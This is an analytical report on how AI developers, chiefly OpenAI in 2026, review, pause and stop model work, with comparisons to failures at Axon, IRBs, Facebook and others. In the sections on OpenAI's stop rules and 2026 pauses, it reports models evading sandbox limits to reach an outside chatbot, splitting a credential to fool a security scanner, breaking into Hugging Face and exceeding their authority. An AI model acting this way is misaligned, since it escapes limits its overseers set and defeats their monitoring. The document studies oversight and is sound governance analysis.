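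A model must then pass alignment tests before employees can use it for ordinary work outside that isolation. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting around a security restriction. Others replay records of real programming tasks from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to see how the new model would behave. Staff also test how easily a monitor can detect bad behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. Detection is easier when a model that cheats writes down its plan to do so.

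Before public release, the company runs more safety tests, including automated attacks, and brings in outside testers for its most capable models. Staff also review the alerts that monitoring raised while employees were using the model. Because these alerts come from real work, they might reveal a failure that nobody thought to test for. This check depends on employees having used the model for long enough and in varied enough ways, so rushing internal use would also weaken the release review.

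OpenAI explains what these reviews examine in more detail than who approves the results. It writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. For external releases, this wording is weaker than Appendix B, which has the group review every deployment the Preparedness Framework covers. OpenAI may have chosen "may" because the sentence also covers research and internal use, where many determinations are too minor for the group. If so, the company could clarify the sentence by listing the determinations that the group must review.

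The word "may" could apply to the committee's oversight as well as to the advisory group. 日本時事新聞 applied it only to the advisory group and reported the committee's oversight as definite. The wording doesn't settle which reading is right. If "may" applies to both, OpenAI could move a model through all three stages without either body reviewing it.

OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 sets a firmer standard, under which the company doesn't deploy a model until the remaining risk is at an acceptable level. These risks include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. If the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved" for further development, internal use or release, but the framework doesn't specify who approves it at that point. In the European Union, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversees these risks, though the framework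 doesn't give it an explicit veto over a release.

The same framework requires a written justification for accepting a risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which it might no longer hold. This is better than the US rule for IRBs, which requires them to explain a refusal but not an approval. Suppose OpenAI accepts the biology model's risk because only vetted laboratories can use its full abilities. If a product team later proposes to open those abilities to everyone, the written justification shows that the earlier approval no longer applies.

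For individual research jobs, the most important approver may be whoever signs the safety case that OpenAI requires. Raj doesn't identify this person. Someone on the research team would share much of the proposer's interest in going ahead, while someone on a separate safety team would be more independent but might not understand the experiment as well.

### Who can stop a run

OpenAI's rules for stopping a dangerous run are more specific than its rules for approving a run. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) requires the safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they can't rule out a critical breach within 30 minutes of an alert. They don't have to ask the chief executive first, so in this situation ordinary staff can stop an activity themselves, whereas the advisory group can't stop a release.

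The rule had an early test on 20 September 2026. An agent working on a search task in a training run was supposed to have no internet access. It found a flaw in the settings of the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used that flaw to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. Staff stopped the run manually about two and a half hours after that.

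If the 30-minute rule applied, the run should have stopped about two hours earlier. A model reaching the internet from a closed environment looks like the kind of breach the rule describes. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that, according to OpenAI, an automatic stop had failed, which left staff unsure whether the run should end. They apparently took the failure as a sign that the run might be allowed to continue.

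OpenAI has since fixed the mechanical part of this problem with Control Room, software that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. The delay comes from the way the system temporarily stores permissions. Because the software acts where the model produces its output, it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a second model watches each frontier model in training and can trigger Control Room to stop the job without an instruction from a person.

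A faster switch doesn't help if people are unsure whether to use it. In September, nearly all the delay came after a person started looking at the alert. The August rule makes three teams jointly responsible for pausing, which makes it easy for each to wait for another. It would be safer to name one person on duty who must stop the run when the 30 minutes are up, and to tell everyone that a failed automatic stop is a reason to stop the run manually.

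### What OpenAI held back in 2026

OpenAI paused training in September 2026, the second such pause in three months by The Insider's count. That year, the company also held back internal use, individual research jobs and a release.

| When | What OpenAI held back | Reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 20 July | Internal use of a long-running model | Unwanted actions that earlier tests had missed | Limited access returned after new tests and monitoring |
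| July | Research jobs in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet through tools | The Hugging Face break-in | Staff assessed jobs one by one |
| Announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Time to secure research systems and extend monitoring | The pause lasted two weeks |
| Announced 18 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Need for more evidence of alignment | It was still on hold that day |
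| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | The model that reached an outside chatbot | Training resumed without internet access |
| Announced 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its authority in tests | OpenAI still cited it as a model held back in November |

Two of these rows concern reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for successful attempts at a task. Pausing this training delays the next model as well as the current one. The pauses show that OpenAI was willing to accept substantial delays for safety, at least after a public incident.

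The first pause also shows what a company can learn from a limited trial. The long-running model had split a login credential into two pieces so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it, then put the pieces back together. Each step might have looked harmless on its own. OpenAI built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, and tested it by replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged the rest to be of low severity. However, OpenAI tested only a small set of cases, and it made that judgement while wanting the model back in use.

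The accounts of these decisions don't establish who made them. OpenAI's announcements in July and August use "we" and name no person or committee. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra to the press, but she may not have made it. Under Appendix B, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on a release, so one of them probably made or approved the decision to hold the model back.

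The announcement is consistent with several different accounts of what happened. The advisory group may have recommended against release and persuaded the chief executive, the chief executive may have decided without the group, or members of the board committee may have warned that they would delay the model. The case would show that OpenAI's review can stop someone determined to go ahead only if a person with authority wanted to release the model and another person or body prevented it. The public record doesn't show whether anyone wanted to release it.

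OpenAI's employees may know more than outsiders because, under the Preparedness Framework, they can ask for summaries of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, except where the information is highly sensitive. They could then compare the recommendation with what leadership did. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but not for models it holds back. It could publish each year how many times leadership departed from the group's advice and in which direction. This would reveal little about any single product and would help outsiders estimate how much the group's advice influences decisions.

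### Paul Christiano joins the board committee

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models. He is a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group PBC, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

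According to a footnote in the Foundation's announcement, Christiano will recuse himself "from all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations" in his government job so that he can take part in OpenAI's own oversight. The recusal deals with the conflict between the two positions, but it also removes an experienced evaluator from the government's work on every developer's models.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the industry as a whole was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but stressed that these figures express his own beliefs and don't come from a precise model.

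Christiano argues that progress could become very fast if AI systems can do AI research, because each improvement would provide more and better researchers for the next. Developers also train agents to get as much reward as possible, which he argues might lead the agents to seek power or hide what they have done. A sudden speed-up would leave less time to find and correct such behaviour. He thinks developers can still reduce the risk by slowing down when necessary, sharing evidence and working towards common standards. He joined because he believes OpenAI could make a large difference if it did these things.

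He also wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that people should judge developers by their behaviour and by results that outsiders can verify. His own appointment should be judged the same way. A director who openly considers the risk too high is more likely to object to a release, but neither Appendix B nor the Foundation's announcement states how many committee members must agree before the committee can delay one. If it takes a majority, Christiano would need other members to agree with him.

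The committee's conduct after the summer's incidents is hard to assess. InternetUA reported on 11 September that Kolter had not commented publicly on them, and that OpenAI had not answered TechCrunch's question about his view of the company's approach. Directors often have good reasons to raise concerns in private, but if they never speak publicly, outsiders can't tell whether a committee argues effectively with leadership or accepts what leadership tells it.

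### The quality of the evidence

Each body in OpenAI's review process depends on the staff who test the models. In *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team*, Goryachev (2026) relays a Financial Times report of 17 August that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which evaluated whether the company's models could aid a biological or cyber attack. OpenAI merged the team into other groups as part of a restructuring before a planned public share sale, five months after hiring the team's leader from Anthropic.

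Goryachev's article is a blog post that repeats another outlet's reporting, so it's weaker evidence than the original report or a statement from OpenAI would be. Even if the account is correct, it doesn't show that the testing stopped, since the same people may do the same work in other groups. The danger is that they now answer to managers with other priorities. A separate team can report an alarming result directly to the advisory group, while a tester inside a product group may first have to persuade a manager who wants to launch.

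Testers can also misjudge a model before they have tested it thoroughly. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. If a review body uses a model's expected abilities to decide how closely to monitor it, underestimating them removes the monitoring that might have revealed the mistake. Monitoring every model that uses tools, as OpenAI now does for internal deployment, avoids relying on that estimate.

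The advisory group also needs a standard for how much evidence is enough. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls the framework clearly better than its predecessor and welcomes its attention to models that might act against their developers' intentions during internal use. But it calls the framework underspecified and "totally inadequate", especially on that risk, because the sections on safeguards generally don't set a required level of assurance.

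This criticism is justified for the central test, whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A reviewer who would tolerate a 1% chance of a severe attack and one who would tolerate only 0.01% can both apply that test honestly and reach opposite conclusions. The boards that monitor drug trials avoid some of this disagreement by setting a statistical limit before they see the results. AI developers can't copy that method exactly, since they have no placebo group and often can't estimate such small probabilities. But they could agree in advance on test results that would rule out a release, such as outside testers getting past the biology safeguards within a set number of hours.

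OpenAI had less time than it expected to update its rules for its most dangerous models. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached "Critical", the framework's highest level. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out that level for its Astra model. Eleven days later it was still planning the update. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the level, meaning that with the right tools Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing the model that week.

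## How internal review fails, and the signs of it

Outsiders see little of how a developer reviews its own decisions, but past failures elsewhere suggest what to look for. In most of the well-known failures, reviewers let a harmful step go ahead. Reviewers can also delay or block useful work, which attracts less attention because few people miss a product or study that never appeared.

### Going around the review body

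An executive can most easily avoid a refusal by not asking the reviewers. Once the company has announced a plan, they have to argue against a public promise. This happened in June 2022 at Axon, the American company that makes the Taser stun weapon.

In spring 2022, Axon's 12-member AI ethics board considered a small trial of a drone carrying a Taser, for use only where a police officer might otherwise fire a gun. The board voted 8 to 4 against the trial, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). Because its advice wasn't binding, the board also told Axon what controls a responsible trial would need, and began writing a public report.

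On 2 June, nine days after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places and link them to cameras with live surveillance. The board had warned against such surveillance for years. Before the announcement, members had urged the company to pull back, but Axon went ahead without the consultation it had promised them.

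Nine of the 12 members of Axon's ethics board resigned (Fortune, 2022). On the day they published their statement, Axon said it was halting the Taser drone project (Balsamo, 2022, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*). Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, regretted that the members had left before the company could address their technical questions. He had presented the drone announcement as part of a necessary public dialogue. Barry Friedman, one of those who resigned, replied that Smith had bypassed the board (Fronteras Desk, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*).

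Axon's review board had no authority to stop a project, but its members' resignations apparently stopped one. The board could use this method only once. Resignation also works only if the company fears the publicity, and it removes the members most willing to object. Axon had followed the board's advice before, for example by keeping facial recognition out of its products, but that record didn't predict what would happen when the chief executive badly wanted to go ahead.

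Microsoft reportedly bypassed the Deployment Safety Board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft has written that the two companies set up the board's processes in 2021 to review frontier models before release, and used them for GPT-4. But Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in 2024 that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. He was repeating what others had told him, according to a New York Times report republished by the NZ Herald. Some OpenAI employees believed that the version tested contained GPT-4, which OpenAI hadn't yet released. A Microsoft spokesman denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model.

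The New Yorker later reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India through Bing without the board's clearance, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. The magazine drew on more than 100 interviews and internal documents, which adds some weight to Kokotajlo's account. However, its sources may include the people who told him about the test.

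An auditor who reads only a review body's files will miss any step that bypassed review, because it has no file. The auditor should instead list the past year's launches, trials and changes in access, and look for a dated approval of each. When a company announces something risky, outsiders can make a rougher check by asking when its review body first saw that particular plan. At Axon, this would have shown that its review board had voted on a different and much smaller plan.

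### Review that changes nothing

Kokotajlo also said that the joint safety board eventually learned of the Indian test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and that it did nothing to stop a wider rollout. In his experience, OpenAI's safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down. A review body can meet regularly and write thorough reports without affecting what the company does.

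Sahoo and colleagues call this "laundering", because people treat a record of careful thought as a substitute for a changed decision. In their toy model, the share of harm that review prevents is

I = D × ρ × r

where D is the amount of documentation, from 0 to 1, ρ is the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce, and r is how much restraint organisations show when they compete. For six people without a veto, ρ is about 0.13, as in the earlier example. The model derives r by weighing the prestige of restraint (γ = 0.3) against its cost (κ = 0.6) and the advantage an organisation gains by showing less restraint than its rivals (β = 0.8). When every organisation makes its best choice given what the others do, r = γ/(2κ + β) = 0.15. Perfect documentation, with D = 1, therefore prevents only about 2% of the harm.

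These inputs are also assumptions, so the useful part is that the factors multiply, not the 2%. If nobody can enforce a decision, ρ is close to zero, and better reports can't make up for it.

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, suggest asking a company how many decisions its reviewers challenged, how many of those then changed, and how many the reviewers stopped. They consider the number of changed decisions the most informative, and would prefer an honest "we have not yet stopped anything" to a description of a process. But a company could inflate the number of changed decisions with trivial edits, or have a low number because its teams improve their proposals before submitting them. It is harder for a company to evade a question about the most expensive change its reviewers obtained in the past year and who opposed it.

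### A body that fails at its founding

Google dissolved its external council on AI ethics about a week after announcing it, before the council had reviewed anything. The council, announced in late March 2019, had eight members who were to meet four times that year. Critics objected to two of them: Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. Thousands of Google employees signed a petition for James's removal, mainly because of her public statements on transgender rights.

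Google had picked the council's members itself and published their names before its staff had reason to trust the selection. When the dispute began, the council had not yet made any decisions, it had no procedure for handling an objection to a member, and Google was free to close it.

There is a case for the appointments. A council on technology that affects everyone should include people most engineers disagree with, and a company that removes members whenever employees protest will end up with a council whose members think like its employees. But Google needed to be able to explain why it chose these particular people. If it had first published its selection criteria and invited nominations, it could have defended a controversial choice as the result of a fair process, or discovered the opposition before naming anyone.

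This weakness is unusually easy to check in advance. Outsiders can look for a charter that explains how members join and leave, what they may decide, and who can abolish the body. Employees can also find out whether the body has a budget, staff and a first case on its agenda. If a company has appointed distinguished members but can't name any decision they will make, it probably put publicity first.

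### Reviewers who depend on the people they review

Commercial IRBs sell reviews to the companies whose studies they judge, so a board that asks difficult questions may lose customers to a faster one. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for the US Congress, tested whether such boards would notice an obviously bad study.

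The investigators invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of the FDA's published examples of significant-risk devices. The investigators sent the study plan to three commercial boards, chosen because their initial paperwork looked less burdensome than other boards' did. One board asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the plan. Another asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would record his incisions, and voted unanimously to reject the study. The investigators couldn't answer either board's questions.

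The third board approved the study unanimously after minor edits, and its minutes described the plan as "probably very safe". The investigators had told the board that the FDA had cleared the device. Nobody at the board checked, although a search of the FDA's public database would have found no clearance. Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* identified the board as Coast IRB and reported that the FDA later found that Coast had broken several rules.

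The GAO also created a fake review board, with invented officials and a mailbox for an office, and advertised "Fast Approval!". A real company sent the board a plan to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others made enquiries. The Department of Health and Human Services registered the fake board online. It then accepted the fake device company's formal promise to follow the research rules, in which the company named the fake board as the reviewer. Officials said they didn't check whether the information in such applications was true.

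One approval out of three is weak evidence of how common the problem was. By the usual statistical method, the true rate could be from about 1% to 91%, and the investigators hadn't chosen the boards at random. The approval also doesn't show that money was the cause, because the two boards that raised serious objections were commercial too. The better evidence of commercial pressure is that a real company responded to an unknown board's promise of speed, though the company may simply have been deceived.

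Members of university review boards can have conflicts of interest too. In a survey that Eric Campbell and colleagues published in *The New England Journal of Medicine* in 2006, more than a third of IRB members at American academic medical centres reported a financial relationship with industry in the previous year. Some whose board had reviewed a study by a company they had ties to, or by its competitor, never told the board about those ties. Most respondents didn't think that such ties had improperly influenced their colleagues, but people are poor judges of this. Excluding everyone with industry experience would deprive a board of useful expertise, so disclosure and recusal are usually better.

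Sometimes the institution reviewing a project has a financial stake in it. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of an inherited liver disorder, died in September 1999, four days after receiving an experimental gene therapy at the University of Pennsylvania. James Wilson, who directed the university's gene therapy institute, had founded a company with an interest in the technology, and both he and the university held shares in the company. The trial had passed the required reviews. The FDA later concluded that the researchers had failed to promptly report serious side effects in earlier volunteers, and had treated Gelsinger although his blood ammonia was above the study's limit.

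Nobody has shown that the shares caused these failures. But the reviewers depended on the researchers to tell them about side effects, and both the lead researcher and the university stood to gain if the therapy succeeded. A technology company's review body is normally in this position because the company employs both the people who report test results and the people who judge them.

Federal inspectors could uncover such problems at IRBs, but they visit few of them. The GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) counted about 2,300 boards in the United States and found that one of the responsible agencies aimed to make only three or four routine inspections a year, a rate at which visiting every board once would take more than 500 years. The agencies also inspect boards in response to complaints, which may be a better use of limited staff but depends on someone noticing a problem. According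 to Penn Medicine's *The Problem*, the GAO also concluded that the two responsible agencies had not assessed the boards' effectiveness.

Senator Warren's office (2023), which had requested the GAO's investigation with other lawmakers, blamed private equity firms that had bought up commercial boards for worsening conflicts of interest, but this was a politician's interpretation of the report. The GAO found that most boards are at universities, and that these reviewed most of the research involving certain experimental drugs between 2012 and 2020.

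An outsider can ask who pays the reviewers, who can dismiss them, and whether they lose anything by refusing. An insider can take a recent approval and check which facts the reviewers verified themselves. A company can also submit a planted proposal with a serious hidden flaw, as the GAO did. It would need to do this repeatedly, because even reviewers who caught ten planted proposals out of ten might still be missing up to about 26% of such flaws, at 95% confidence.

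### Gaps between review bodies

Review can also fail when every body follows its own rules. In January 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week, showing some of them fewer cheerful posts and others fewer gloomy ones. The users' own posts then shifted very slightly in the same direction. A Facebook researcher and two academics with ties to Cornell University published the results in 2014. Facebook hadn't told the users about the experiment and relied for consent on the general terms they had accepted when they joined.

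Cornell's IRB decided it didn't have to review the study, because Facebook had run the experiment and the university's researchers had worked only with the results. Federal rules didn't require Facebook to get an IRB's approval, because it was a private company paying for its own research. Each position was defensible, but together they meant that no independent ethics committee approved the experiment before it began. The journal that published the study later added an expression of concern about consent but didn't retract the article.

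The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and colleagues defended the study in *Nature*. Companies constantly change what users see, usually without disclosing the effects, and the group feared that condemning the published experiments would lead companies to run the rest in secret. They had a point, because the users in the experiment probably ran no more risk than users affected by an ordinary redesign. But that is also a reason to review redesigns that might affect people's moods, whether or not anyone plans to publish the results.

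An ethics committee examined a 2025 project beforehand but couldn't enforce its advice. Researchers at the University of Zurich spent months posting AI-written comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The researchers gave some accounts invented identities, including those of a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and the people who replied didn't know they were in a study.

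The university's committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to respect the platform's rules, but they did neither. According to the forum's moderators, the researchers also began tailoring arguments to each user's apparent age, sex and politics without going back to the committee. After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but said it couldn't forbid publication. The researchers eventually decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter review of such studies.

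The researchers argued that society needs to know how persuasive AI can be, and that people who knew about the experiment would have behaved differently. Both claims are plausible and support some research with incomplete disclosure. But a committee with the power to refuse could have considered whether this study needed invented trauma victims, and whether it could have used volunteers who agreed beforehand to some deception.

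An insider can test for both gaps by listing the company's last ten experiments on users and noting, for each, which body could have refused it and what would have happened if the team had ignored the refusal. If either answer is blank, there is a gap. Outsiders can read a published study's ethics statement and, if a university claims exemption because a company collected the data, ask who reviewed the collection.

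### Warnings that don't reach the reviewers

A review body can have full authority and still approve a dangerous step because it doesn't know what someone else in the company has seen. For a warning to have an effect, someone has to notice a problem, realise that it matters, report it and get the reviewers to act. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the warning works about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). A second, independent route with the same chances would raise the probability that at least one works to about 65%.

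The Hugging Face incident seems to have involved a failure at the second of these steps. According to an international scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly, whose findings Rosenbacke and colleagues relay, OpenAI engineers saw some unauthorised network traffic in May 2026 but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July, the month of the break-in. Until then, a reviewer could have approved further tests in good faith, because nobody had recognised the traffic as a reason to stop them.

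The engineers' reaction may have been reasonable, because large computer networks produce many odd signals and most turn out to be harmless. To judge whether they should have reacted more strongly, an investigator would need to know how many similar signals they saw that spring and how unusual this one looked. But a review body can ask for unexplained signals as well as confirmed incidents, so that someone who knows what the models are doing can examine them together.

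After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own model evaluations. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Spot checks would probably have missed them. If each case appeared in only one record, a random sample of 1,000 records would have had about a 3% chance of including any of the four.

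Insiders can measure the time between the first recorded trace of an incident and when the review body heard of it. They can also check whether staff searched old records for similar cases. Outsiders can compare the dates in published incident reports, and should be wary of a report that starts its timeline on the day the company understood the problem.

### Staff who are afraid to speak

Employees who recognise a problem may still keep quiet if speaking could cost them their jobs or savings. In 2024 Kokotajlo and other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for better protection. OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused and was prepared to give up shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his wealth.

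OpenAI answered that it had never taken back anyone's earned shares and would not do so. It also released former employees from the agreements and pointed to its anonymous hotline for concerns. Lawrence Lessig, the law professor who advised the group, said that whistleblower protection usually covers reports of illegal activity. An employee who thinks a lawful release is too dangerous may therefore have no protection.

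In October 2026, three safety employees wrote to OpenAI's board committee and advisory group, a week after the company dismissed them. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that the dismissals made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. Two of the three had helped information reach reviewers. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face incident, and Jasmine Wang had jointly led the company's work on safety cases.

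They deny leaking information to the press and write that their dealings with outsiders were within their job mandates. Korbak had tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing during the investigation. Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting and asked for the access to be removed when she no longer needed it, but the IT department didn't remove it. When she later opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

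The letter gives one side of the dispute, without OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals. A company can properly dismiss someone for disclosing confidential material or reading an executive's private messages, and the letter alone doesn't show whether OpenAI had evidence of either. But even if the dismissals were justified, cautious employees who can't tell which conduct led to them will probably avoid anything similar, including the contact with outside evaluators that the company wants them to have.

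Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which it could do without discussing anyone's dismissal. They also ask it to keep its September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and not to reduce staff's ability to follow a model's reasoning.

Employees can easily check whether such a rule exists. They can also check whether people who objected to a decision a year ago still have comparable jobs, and whether a concern can reach the review body without passing through a manager. Outsiders can read severance terms when these become public. The number of concerns employees raise is harder to interpret, because it falls both when problems become rarer and when people become frightened. A sharp drop soon after a dismissal is more likely to be caused by fear.

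### Delay, inconsistency and blocked work

Reviewers who refuse too much can also do serious harm. Someone hurt in an approved study can complain or sue, while patients who would have benefited from a refused study usually never learn of it. Reviewers who mainly worry about blame therefore have a reason to refuse or to ask for one more change. In a company, pressure to launch usually favors approval, but this may change after a public incident.

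A project in Michigan showed the harm of excessive caution unusually clearly. Intensive care units there had adopted a checklist for inserting catheters, the tubes that carry drugs into a large vein. It reminded doctors to take basic precautions, such as washing their hands and disinfecting the patient's skin. Within three months, the median unit's rate of catheter infections had fallen from 2.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to zero. The project had no control group, so other changes may have contributed.

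Johns Hopkins University, which led the project, had classed it as exempt from full ethics review. In 2007, after a complaint, the federal office that enforces the research rules held that the project was research on human subjects and needed both consent and ethics approval at the hospitals. The researchers stopped collecting data and postponed plans to extend the project to other states. After public criticism, the office announced in February 2008 that the hospitals could continue because they were now using the checklist as ordinary care. It added that the original study would probably have qualified for a quick review without individual consent.

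The office had a legal argument, because the researchers had gathered data systematically to learn whether the checklist worked. But a hospital could have introduced the same checklist without asking an ethics committee if it didn't study the results, so the requirement fell on hospitals that were trying to find out whether they were helping patients. Meyer's group made a similar complaint about Facebook, whose published experiment drew far more criticism than its routine changes.

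Inconsistent decisions are another sign of trouble. Lee Green and colleagues reported in 2006 that they had submitted one observational study to the review boards of 43 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. One board exempted it from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too risky. The process took 19 months and about 4,680 hours of staff time. Some variation is reasonable because clinics serve different patients, but that can hardly explain a range from exemption to rejection.

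A company can measure its own consistency by sending some proposals to two groups of reviewers who don't know each other's answers. It should allow for agreement by chance. Two groups that each approve 80% of proposals at random will agree 68% of the time, because both approve 64% and both refuse 4%, so an agreement rate of 70% would be a poor result. High agreement doesn't prove good judgement, since both groups may make the same mistake.

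The company should also record how long each decision takes and why reviewers requested changes. If reviewers mostly correct the wording of forms, they have less time to examine the risks. The company can also follow up on refusals. If a competitor later took the same step without harm, the refusal may have been too cautious, although a few safe outcomes don't prove that the step was safe, because a step with a 5% chance of disaster will usually end well.

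### The signs side by side

Any of these signs can have an innocent explanation, so it makes sense to look further when one appears, though several at once are harder to explain away.

| Failure | Case | What an insider can check | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass | Axon's drone; the reported GPT-4 test in India | Whether every launch and trial has a dated approval | When the review body first saw the announced plan |
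| Review without effect | Kokotajlo's account of the joint safety board | The costliest change that reviewers obtained last year | Published numbers of challenged, changed and stopped decisions |
| Poor founding | Google's external council | Whether the body has a budget and a first case | Whether a charter covers appointment, powers and abolition |
| Dependence on the client | The GAO's fake device; Gelsinger's death | Which facts reviewers verified; results of planted proposals | Who pays the reviewers and who can dismiss them |
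| Gap in scope | Facebook's news feed experiment | Experiments that no body could have refused | Ethics statements that claim exemption because a company collected the data |
| Unenforceable advice | Zurich's Reddit experiment | What happens when a team ignores a refusal | Whether the body's rules describe its decisions as binding |
| Missing information | The traffic seen before the Hugging Face break-in | Time from the first trace to the first report to reviewers | Whether published timelines start at the first trace |
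| Fear of speaking | OpenAI's exit agreements; the October 2026 letter | What happened to people who objected a year ago | Severance terms and published rules on contact with evaluators |
| Excessive caution | The Michigan checklist | Time to decision; agreement between two independent groups | Whether reviewers treat similar proposals differently |

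## Designing a body that can refuse its own company

Axon's chief executive could ignore his ethics board because its advice didn't bind him, and Google could close its council within days because no charter prevented it. A company sets these rules when it founds a review body, usually long before the first hard case. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) divides the choices into five questions: what the body is responsible for, what legal structure it has, who sits on it, how it decides and whether its decisions bind the company, and what resources it needs.

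A body that has to refuse proposals should have few tasks. Companies may also want it to write ethical principles or advise on strategy. This has some value because members who help early learn how the company works, but those who help plan a launch will later have to judge their own work. Sahoo and colleagues would limit a veto to the transfer and deployment of technology, leaving research and publication free, so that nobody can use it to suppress unwelcome findings. That limit suits a university better than an AI developer, because AI models can do harm before they are deployed. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test before their release.

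### Legal form

| Form | Where its power comes from | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee of employees | A policy that management wrote | Members know the systems and the people | Management can overrule or dissolve it |
| Committee of the board of directors | The directors' authority over the chief executive | It can order management to stop | Part-time members depend on management's reports |
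| Separate organisation with a contract | The contract | Members don't work for the company | The company can break the contract and pay damages |
| Trust with special shares | The right to elect directors | Managers can't easily remove it | It is too indirect to stop a single launch |

Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on disputed posts on Facebook and Instagram, is a separate organisation funded by a trust into which Meta pays several years' money in advance. A contract that sets up this kind of arrangement binds the company. But a court that finds a breach will usually award compensation rather than order the company to keep its promise, and compensation does little good once a developer has published a model's weights.

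Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. Over several years, the trust could use this power to change who runs the company, but it would have to work through those directors to stop an imminent release.

The strongest way to give a body the power to stop a particular step is probably to write that power into the company's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document. Changing the certificate normally takes a vote of the shareholders as well as the directors, so a chief executive can't remove the power in the week of a launch. Few companies are likely to do this voluntarily. A committee of directors is easier to set up and can already give the chief executive orders.

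### Boeing's employees and the regulator

A committee of employees is the cheapest option, and aviation has long used something similar. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of a manufacturer's employees check and certify parts of its aircraft on the agency's behalf. These employees know the design far better than a visiting official could, but the manufacturer pays them and controls their careers.

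Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude from them that the checker must be someone other than the maker. Investigators later found that some Boeing employees who acted for the FAA had felt undue pressure from the company. The FAA's own staff also lacked important information about the flight-control software involved, so this finding doesn't show that pressure caused the crashes.

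Congress kept the system but changed it through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Under the law, manufacturers need the FAA's approval for the employees they select, and supervisors at makers of large aircraft may not interfere with those employees' work. The manufacturer still pays them. The reform suggests that legislators thought the employees' knowledge was worth keeping if someone outside the company had a say in choosing them.

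An AI developer could copy both changes by letting outsiders approve its employee reviewers and by making it a disciplinary offence to pressure those reviewers. The protection would be weaker than in aviation, where a manager who interferes breaks the law.

### Choosing, keeping and paying members

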